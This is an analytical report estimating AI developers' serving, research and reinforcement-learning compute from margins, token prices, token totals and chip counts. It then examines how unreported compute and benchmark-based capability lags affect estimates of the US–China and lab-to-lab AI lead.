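For 2025, the bottom of the margin range is much more plausible than the top. The Information's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reports that, as of December, Anthropic expected a 40% margin for the year. A news report on Longport gives a margin of about 38% after including the cost of free users, and expected training costs of about $4.1 billion. Those training costs plus $2.7 billion for serving equal the reported compute bill of $6.8 billion. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures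 probably all come from the same company projections. Still, serving most likely took a little over a third of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

That margin would have been far off for the years before and after. According to The Information, Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024, so serving cost 1.94 times revenue. Revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, which puts 2024 revenue at about $380 million. Serving therefore cost about $740 million in 2024, or 30% of that year's $2.5 billion cloud bill. An outsider who applied the 40–80% margin range to 2024 would have estimated serving costs of $80–230 million, too low by a factor of three to ten.

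Revenue growth is also a poor guide to the growth of serving compute. On these figures, Anthropic's serving costs grew less than fourfold in 2025 while revenue grew twelvefold. Revenue continued to grow faster than serving costs into 2026. Galileo Research (2026) repeats an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% while annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $44 billion. That implies serving costs rose at most 2.4-fold, from $5.6 billion to $13.2 billion a year, while revenue rose almost fivefold.

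Outsiders can't determine the margin on serving even for the first half of 2026, for which they have audited revenue. At a 70% margin, serving would have cost $4.9 billion, or 55% of the $8.95 billion compute bill. The press figure of $2.4 billion for serving, or 27% of the bill, implies a margin of 85%. A 15-point difference in margin therefore about doubles the estimate of serving's share of compute.

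### What the revenue line mixes together

Applying a single margin to all of a company's revenue treats every customer as equally profitable. This is least accurate for subscribers, who pay a fixed fee for a usage allowance. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, which would buy two million output tokens from Sonnet 5.5 at list prices. A subscriber who uses 200,000 of those tokens in a month pays the same as one who uses all two million.

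Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 at $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21% of the total) and $26.3 billion from usage-based sales. If usage-based sales had a 70% margin and subscriptions only broke even, serving would have cost $14.8 billion, almost 50% more than the $10 billion implied by a 70% margin on all revenue. The break-even assumption is only an illustration, but the revenue figures don't rule it out.

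*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this problem by modelling Anthropic's finances from the bottom up, by product, price tier and customer type. Whether its July headline proved correct depends on the definition of profit. Anthropic later reported an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, but its adjusted operating profit, which excludes items such as stock-based pay, was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin.

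Free users bring in no revenue but use chips. Counting them lowers Anthropic's 2025 margin from 40% to 38%, which suggests they cost only about $90 million, so leaving them out would hardly matter. For OpenAI it could matter a great deal, since Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. If a company records the cost of free users as marketing, the price formula leaves out the chips that serve them.

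Sales through cloud companies cause a different problem, because an AI company can count the revenue in two ways. Anthropic counts all of it as its own, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that it records the cloud companies' cut as a sales and marketing cost. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, which keeps $30, and the compute costs $40. Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a margin of 60%, which correctly implies $40 for compute. A company that counted only its own $70 would report a margin of 43%. Applying that margin to the full $100 would give $57 for compute, which is 43% too high.

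Epoch AI's estimate of compute for these cloud sales depends on an uncertain gross margin. Anthropic reportedly gave cloud companies about half of its gross margin on them, and those payments came to $360 million in 2025. If the margin was 40%, the payments were 20% of sales, so sales were $1.8 billion and the compute behind them cost $1.1 billion. If the margin was 80%, sales were $0.9 billion and the compute cost only $0.2 billion. Compute for these sales was therefore between 3% and 16% of Anthropic's compute bill, a range that includes Epoch AI's rough figure of 10%.

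The price formula still works after price cuts, provided that revenue and margin come from the same period. But price cuts make revenue a misleading measure of usage. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Reported revenue grew 47%, and the same usage would have produced 52% growth without the cuts.

A lower price does not necessarily mean that a token takes less compute. The developer may have moved to newer chips, improved its software, switched to a smaller model, or accepted a thinner margin to win customers. OpenAI has aggressively cut its API prices to attract developers, according to Sacra, and its gross margin had already fallen from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, below its forecast of 46%. The Information attributes the pressure on margins to cloud server costs that grew faster than revenue.

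### Why the same token can cost 260 times as much

When a provider handles more requests together, each chip produces more tokens, but each customer waits longer for the next one. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* call the speed each user sees "interactivity" and treat its trade-off with total output as basic to every inference system.

The effect on cost is very large. SemiAnalysis' benchmark page comparing Nvidia's H100 and B200 on *DeepSeek-R1* uses requests with about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out:

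| Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens, H100 | Cost per million tokens, B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 tokens a second | $1.36 | $0.11 |
| 71 tokens a second | $4.86 | $0.54 |
| 100 tokens a second | $15.70 | $1.09 |

Running the same model at 100 tokens a second instead of 42 costs roughly ten times as much on either chip. The figures assume rental prices of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $1.95 for a B200, so these prices explain very little of the difference in cost between the chips. At the lowest speed, a million tokens take about 1.05 H100-hours or 0.056 B200-hours. If each B200 counts as 2.3 H100e, the H100 still needs about eight times as much nominal compute.

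In a later comparison on *DeepSeek-R1*, using July 2026 rental prices and 4-bit numbers, a million tokens cost $0.06 on GB200 chips at 85 tokens a second and $1.78 at 219. Across the two sets of results, the lowest and highest costs differ by a factor of about 260 for a model of the same size. Providers that charge a premium for a fast tier therefore earn more per token on it but may also use far more chip time. An outsider who doesn't know how much traffic goes to each tier can't choose a single cost per token.

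Software can also change the cost quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4 performed poorly on AMD's chips at release, and that engineers improved its performance more than a hundredfold within 26 days. This is an extreme case, because few companies would serve many customers on software in that initial state. But a utilisation figure from a benchmark can be out of date within weeks, and DeepSeek's 10% from February 2025 is now old evidence about other companies.

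### Guessing a closed model's size

The volume formula requires the number of active parameters, which some outsiders try to infer from a closed model's price or speed. They can test this method on open models, whose sizes are public.

A higher price per token doesn't necessarily mean a larger model. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same architecture and the same number of active parameters, yet DeepSeek charged much more for R1. R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and customers may have been willing to pay more for the result, but neither changes how much arithmetic it does per token. Anthropic charges five times as much for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, and that ratio could reflect model size, demand, longer conversations or all three.

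Throughput is no better a guide to how much compute a model uses per token. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects results for open models on H100 servers. With 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, which uses all its 253 billion parameters on every token, produced 5,200 tokens a second on eight chips. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, produced 1,300 tokens a second on ten chips. Nemotron does almost seven times as much arithmetic per token, so an outsider who assumed that the faster model used less compute per token would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

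The likely explanation is that ten chips are far too few to run R1 efficiently, because they have to hold all of its 671 billion parameters, not just the active ones. DeepSeek spread the work of generating output over groups of 144 chips and got 1,850 tokens a second from each chip, 14 times as many as in the small setup. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the same pattern, with output per server rising as more servers share the work. A company needs a lot of traffic to fill such a large group of chips, more than a small provider of the same model has.

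The speed a single user sees gives a little more information, because a chip can't generate a token faster than it can read the model's active parameters from memory. Dividing memory bandwidth by tokens per second gives the most data the chips could have read per token. vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, reports 262 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3.2, using four chips to generate them. If those were H100s, each with 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, they could have read at most 51 gigabytes per token, or 51 billion parameters in 8-bit form. If they were B200s, with 8 terabytes per second each, the limit is 122 billion. The model has about 37 billion active parameters, so both limits hold but are loose.

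Even those limits assume one token per reading of the parameters. vLLM used a technique in which the model drafts three extra tokens and checks them together, so one reading can produce up to four tokens. An outsider who didn't know this would set the limit up to four times too low, and could rule out the model's true size. Chip type, number format, number of chips and drafting method are all private for a closed model, so outsiders can use speed to rule out some very large sizes, but not to estimate size accurately enough for the volume formula.

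### Why published token totals can't be compared

Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and Chinese officials have all announced token totals, but outsiders can't use them to rank companies or countries without knowing which tokens each total counts. DeepSeek's traffic on a single day was 776 billion tokens counting all input and output, 434 billion without cached input, and 168 billion counting only output. Two companies with identical traffic could therefore publish totals that differ by a factor of 4.6.

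Token totals can also differ in scope. One may cover all of a company's products and another only its API. A search engine that adds a short AI summary to every page can process a huge number of tokens with a small model. A national total may include tokens that a company has already announced as its own, so adding the two could count those tokens twice. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

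Outsiders often can't see reasoning tokens. Huawei's cloud service allows R1 up to 32,000 of them per request, the same limit it sets for output. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, an estimate based on visible answers misses about 91% of the tokens generated. Providers' totals can include reasoning tokens, but a reader has to know whether they do.

Even if a company defined exactly which tokens it counts, outsiders could estimate compute from the total only if they knew which models it served. Serving ten trillion tokens a day would take about 23,000 H800s with DeepSeek's models, traffic and efficiency, which would be a small part of a leading developer's fleet at the end of 2025. If the models had ten times the active parameters and utilisation stayed the same, it would take about 230,000, a substantial part of the fleet.

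Public token rankings are also weak evidence of serving compute. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna third by tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth for the week ending 18 August 2026. According to Sacra, OpenRouter cautions that token volume does not translate directly into requests, users or spending. It doesn't translate directly into compute either, and most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's traffic may not pass through OpenRouter.

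Token totals are most useful for following one company over time, if the company keeps counting tokens the same way. Even then, token growth overstates compute growth when customers move to smaller models or cached tokens make up a larger share of the total, and understates it when customers move to larger models.

### What a price says about reinforcement learning

Rollouts and customers' answers are both produced by inference, so token prices are some evidence of what a rollout costs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calls inference throughput a critical bottleneck for RL because training needs large numbers of samples quickly. At $2 per chip-hour and 1,850 tokens a second per chip, DeepSeek's output cost about $0.30 per million tokens, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens cost about $0.003 to generate. R1's list price for the same number of tokens was $0.022.

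The price of tokens is normally an upper limit on the cost of generating them, as it is here, but a company may sell below cost, as Anthropic did in 2024. Rollouts may cost less to generate than customers' tokens, because no user is waiting and the developer can process larger batches. They may instead cost more, because a few very long attempts can leave chips idle. The price of output tokens also doesn't cover scoring the rollouts or updating the model.

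Token prices cannot show how many rollouts a developer generated. DeepSeek could have charged customers the same prices whether it generated a million rollouts or a billion. At $0.003 each, a million would have cost $3,000 and a billion $3 million, which is more than half of what V3's entire training would have cost at the same hourly rate.

Token volumes don't reveal RL compute either, because customers' traffic excludes rollouts. The closest evidence in DeepSeek's account is the drop in serving at night. On average, serving used 51 fewer servers, or about 410 fewer chips, than at its peak, leaving those chips free for other work. If they had only generated rollouts, at the same speed as serving, they could have produced about 66 billion tokens a day, or 6.6 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek didn't say how it divided those chips between RL and other research, and it could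 also have run RL on chips that never served customers.

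## How much unreported compute changes an estimated lead

Unreported compute changes an estimated lead only if it makes up a larger share of one developer's total than of the other's. If a database lists ten times as much training compute for one developer as for another, and each really used five times the listed amount, the lead is still tenfold.

### The distortion formula

Call the leader A and the follower B. The recorded ratio between them is r, and each developer's total-to-recorded ratio, m, is its total compute divided by its recorded compute. Then:

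> true ratio of A to B = r × mA ÷ mB

A lead in years is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of g, the factor by which compute grows each year. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the hidden compute adds a fixed amount of time to the recorded lead:

> error in years = ln(mA ÷ mB) ÷ ln(g)

The error in months is therefore the same whether the recorded lead is twofold or fiftyfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, mA has to be about 12% higher than mB to add one month. If mB is more than r times mA, B is really ahead.

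The value of g matters almost as much as the value of m. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Its research compute probably grew more slowly in 2025, because research fell from about 74% of compute spending to about 55%. If total compute grew fourfold, research compute would have grown threefold. The examples below use g = 4 and, to allow for slower growth, g = 2.5. Strictly, g should be the follower's growth rate, which outsiders rarely know for small developers.

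### Worked examples

The shares of research compute spending that went to final training runs give real values for m. OpenAI's share was 9.6%, so its m is 10.4. MiniMax's 22.6% gives 4.4, and Z.ai's 12.3% gives 8.1. OpenAI's final runs cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's, but its research compute cost 35 times as much. Comparing only the final runs would therefore understate OpenAI's advantage by a factor of 2.4. Against Z.ai, the ratio is 18 for final runs and 23 for research compute, so the understatement is a factor of 1.3.

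| Comparison | mA ÷ mB | Error at g = 4 | Error at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Z.ai: final runs used in place of all research | 1.3 | 2 months | 3 months |
| RL equal to pretraining for the leader, a tenth of it for the follower | 1.8 | 5 months | 8 months |
| OpenAI and MiniMax: final runs used in place of all research | 2.4 | 7 months | 11 months |
| RL twice pretraining for the leader, a tenth of it for the follower | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months |
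| United States and China: smuggled and rented chips left out | 0.4 | −8 months | −12 months |

A positive error means that the recorded figures understate the leader's advantage, and a negative one means that they overstate it.

The two RL rows are hypothetical and assume the record covers only pretraining. In the milder case, the leader's true total is 2 times its recorded compute and the follower's is 1.1 times. The more extreme case uses both ends of the 10–200% range for closed frontier models, which gives the largest distortion possible within that range. Measured in chip-hours, the milder case changes the lead by about 8 months instead of 5 months at g = 4, because RL runs at lower utilisation than pretraining.

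The RL and research errors can also compound. Denain and Wu count RL as part of a final run, so a record that covers only pretraining misses both the RL and the experiments. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.8 gives 4.3, or just over a year at g = 4. But some records already include RL. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, so the R1 entry apparently includes an allowance for RL, and adding RL to it would count it twice.

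Denain and Wu's 90% range for MiniMax's share, excluding its Hailuo video models, extends a factor of about 1.9 either side of the median. If all three companies' shares are that uncertain and the errors are independent, the ratio of any two is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. At g = 4, the correction would then range from roughly zero to 15 months for MiniMax and from −6 to +10 months for Z.ai, so even the direction of Z.ai's correction is unclear.

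The figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's are for calendar 2024, while the midpoint of MiniMax's spending period is nine months later and that of Z.ai's is six months later. If OpenAI's research spending was growing 1.8-fold a year, it was about 55 times MiniMax's over the same period, not 35 times. The share OpenAI spent on final runs may also have changed. If it still spent $480 million on final runs in 2025 while its research compute spending rose to $9 billion, the share fell to about 5%, and the distortion against MiniMax would be 4.2, or about a year at g = 4.

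When comparing two individual models, errors in the recorded compute ratio r can easily outweigh these effects. Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, labeled Speculative, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, labeled Likely. The recorded ratio is 16, or about two years at g = 4. Taking the two labels' error bands at face value, that ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 60 either way, which changes the lead by three years, far more than any difference in RL within the usual range would.

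### Do leaders have more hidden compute?

Actual leads may be larger than the records show. A developer at the frontier has many plausible research directions and nobody to copy, so it needs more experiments for each model it releases. It also tends to scale up new methods such as RL first. If both claims are true, mA is larger than mB and every recorded lead is too small.

The spending shares barely support the exploration premise, since only MiniMax's share differs much from OpenAI's, and only when Hailuo is included. The RL premise was probably true in late 2024, when OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models. It is less certain now that a follower such as Cursor reports using more compute for post-training than went into its base model.

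Secrecy widens the error in r in both directions, but it does not imply a high m. Some leading labs are more secretive than the labs behind them, yet a lab that publishes nothing may do very little RL, and an open one may do a great deal.

China's hidden chips more than double the compute available to its companies, while the United States has no comparable hidden supply. Comparing only legally owned chips therefore overstates the American lead over China by about 8 months at g = 4.

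### Can followers skip the experiments?

Another argument is that total research compute *overstates* the leaders' lead, even if they spend more on experiments. It assumes that experiments mostly produce knowledge and that the knowledge spreads. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, thinks that ideas leak constantly through papers, conversations with the models and hired researchers, and that this is why all the big companies are within a year or so of each other.

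A small leak is enough to matter. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs, and MiniMax's entire research compute bill was $141 million. Suppose MiniMax learned from OpenAI what it would otherwise have spent 4% of that $4.5 billion to discover. Its effective research budget would rise to about $320 million. OpenAI's would be about 16 times as large, close to the 15-fold ratio of their final runs. With a 10% leak, OpenAI's effective lead would be only about eightfold. (Treating knowledge as if it were compute is crude, but it shows how sensitive the answer is.)

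The argument is strongest for a follower that only wants to reach the leader's current position. Knowledge takes time to spread, and a developer that wants to overtake the leader has to explore for itself. It also still has to pay for the final run. So the argument doesn't refute the correction in the table. OpenAI did use far more research compute than MiniMax, but it is unclear how much of the advantage it kept to itself.

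### Serving as a burden and as a reserve

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, even with record spending. When chips are that scarce, those used to serve customers are unavailable for research, so a company with many users has less research compute than one would infer from its total number of chips.

Accounting for the share of compute that goes to research changes the estimated lead little for the two largest independent American labs. OpenAI had about 1.46 times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. If research took 55% of OpenAI's compute and 63% of Anthropic's, roughly their shares of spending that year, OpenAI had 1.28 times Anthropic's research compute. The difference between 1.46 and 1.28 equals about one month of lead at g = 4. Research shares would have to differ much more, such as 80% against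 40%, to change the lead by six months.

Serving customers also brings in money to buy chips. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese lab with few customers may be able to use nearly all its chips for research, but it has less money to buy more. Over a year or two, the revenue from customers probably matters more than the chips needed to serve them.

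The opposing view is that serving compute is a reserve, because a company could turn customers away and use the freed chips for research. *Compute Forecast*, the AI 2027 supplement from April 2025, projected a shift of this kind, with the leading company using only 20% of its compute for outside customers by 2027, 35% for experiments and 20% for synthetic data. So far, OpenAI has instead devoted a growing share of its compute spending to serving.

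If OpenAI redirected all its serving compute to research, its research compute would rise 1.8-fold, equivalent to about five months of growth at g = 4. If Anthropic did the same, the lead would shift about four months in its favour. If both did, the ratio of their research compute would equal the ratio of their fleets, so serving compute matters mainly if only one of them redirects it. Starting from the 1.28 figure, Anthropic would pass OpenAI if it redirected all its serving compute while OpenAI kept serving customers.

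A company is unlikely to switch all the chips that serve its models to training, because it would lose most of its revenue and because some of the chips belong to cloud companies that serve the models under their own contracts. Smaller switches, like DeepSeek's nightly one, are more realistic.

### Do chip totals settle the matter?

Comparing two developers' total chips can misstate the lead in research compute, because they may use different shares of their chips for research. If A has T times as many chips as B, A's lead in research compute is T multiplied by A's research share and divided by B's. If each share can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, that lead can be anywhere from half of T to twice T. Some analysts would still compare totals because research can't use more chips than a developer has, but that fact doesn't limit the ratio between two developers' research compute.

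That is enough to reverse a lead of 1.5 times, such as OpenAI's over Anthropic. It isn't enough to reverse the American lead over China, which is 4.9 times when smuggled and rented chips are counted as Chinese. To do that, China would need to put almost five times as large a share of its compute into research as the US does, for example 80% against 16%. When the gap is large, chip totals can show which side is ahead, but the size of the lead remains uncertain by several months.

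National totals are also a weak measure because they include much compute that has nothing to do with frontier AI. The five leading American developers had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly two fifths of the compute available to American companies. AI 2027's forecast assumed that about a fifth of the compute China used in late 2024 went to developing advanced general AI. If that share also applied to the 3.0 million H100e available to Chinese companies a year later, the ratio between frontier efforts would be about 10, twice the national ratio. The one-fifth figure is an old guess, so this result only indicates how far the estimate could move.

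The AI Futures Project argues that the concentration of chips in a single project matters more than the national total. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, yet forecast a Chinese lag of only three to six months. In its scenario, China concentrates 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American project has 15–20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. At the 3.4-fold annual growth that AI 2027 projected for the leading company, that ratio amounts to a lead of four to seven months, whereas the fivefold national ratio would amount to 16 months. At the end of 2025, though, China's compute was still divided among many companies.

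### Lags measured from capabilities

Test scores offer a check on compute-based estimates of a lead if they are calculated without compute data. The Epoch Capabilities Index meets this condition because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, fits its statistical model without data on time or compute. The model assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty so that together they predict the observed scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

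On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In a newer comparison, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 points, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which would make the gap seven months. So the method of converting scores into time can change the estimate by three months.

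The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3, which covers about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a switch in November to a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare two AI models directly.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method assumes that a model's chance of solving a benchmark task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

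CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. On one of them, which asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a widely used public science test, the scores were 90% and 96%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about two months behind. The choice of tests alone changed the estimated lag by six months, as much as a twofold error in compute would at g = 4.

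Later reports give a similar range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for its four-month figure, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives up to nine months. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched one closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different index, so a short lag behind one American model doesn't imply a short lag behind the leader.

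Other measures of a lead don't convert into time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Even with a gap that small, the lag can be many months if the scores are bunched together.

### Why the lags are shorter than the compute gap

If compute triples every year, a 4.9-fold American advantage equals a lead of 17 months, and the 12-fold advantage in legally owned chips equals a lead of 27 months. Most of the capability lags are between four and nine months. Compute lags and capability lags measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that China has much more hidden compute than anyone has found, or that its labs are exceptionally efficient.

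AI capability improves through better methods as well as more compute. Suppose that both countries have equally good methods on any given date, and that better methods make compute h times as effective each year. A follower with less compute then reaches the leader's old capability level sooner than its old compute level:

> capability lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(g × h)

Patel and Han's small-scale experiments imply that h was about 1.9 for pretraining between 2019 and 2025, if the gains from data and recipes multiply. With g = 3, the 4.9-fold advantage would then mean a capability lag of 11 months instead of 17. If h were 3, the lag would be about 9 months, which is close to CAISI's estimate without assuming any extra hidden chips. The 12-fold ratio would still give 17 months at h = 1.9, so the mismatch depends heavily on which compute ratio is used.

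The mismatch is larger for individual companies. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out eight months after GPT-5 with almost the same index score, 149.9 against 150.0. OpenAI's research compute bill was 23 times Z.ai's in the periods with data. At g = 4 and h = 1.9, that ratio should produce a lag of about 19 months. Z.ai may have expanded quickly after mid-2025, but it would have needed to close most of the compute gap for compute alone to explain the shorter lag.

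When a follower distills a stronger model, meaning it trains its own model on the stronger model's outputs, it benefits from experiments and RL that the leader paid for, so its capability lag understates the gap in compute. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), expects that the performance gap would be bigger without distillation. The direct evidence that Z.ai used distillation is weak. Denain and Wu mention a finding by the testing company Andon Labs that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but GLM-5 could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

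Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. In a simulated 32-step network attack run by British and American government testers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while leading American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of writing software exploits, those American models fully succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If so, a lag calculated mostly from popular public benchmarks would be too short for abilities that are harder to copy. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight developers seem to tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which could make the measured gap too small.

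Recorded compute and test scores can be only loosely connected. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and about two weeks later Alibaba released a Qwen3 model with 4.8 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 had about 100 times the recorded compute but scored only 1.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index, 147.4 against 145.8. Even at the bottom of the combined error band, Grok 4 used more compute. Benchmark tuning, distillation or a less efficient training recipe at xAI could each partly explain why the scores were so close, but the index can't distinguish their effects.

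Unreleased models affect the comparison in a way that resembles the distortion formula. If A waits dA months before releasing a model and B waits dB, then:

> true capability lag = measured lag + dA − dB

CAISI compared only publicly released models and estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind the American leader. Release delays don't affect that estimate if they were equal, but if the American leader waited four months longer than DeepSeek to release its model, the real lag was twelve months. American labs do hold back strong models, and OpenAI's record of pretraining losses includes one of them. Outsiders know even less about what Chinese labs have not released.

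Copying, benchmark tuning and longer American release delays would all make the measured lag shorter than the true gap in what the labs can build on their own. A short capability lag is therefore weak evidence that the compute gap is small, and we can't use it to estimate how much compute a follower is hiding. A long lag would be more informative. If Chinese models fell two years behind despite the help they can get from American ones, it would be hard to believe that their developers had large amounts of undetected compute and were using it well.
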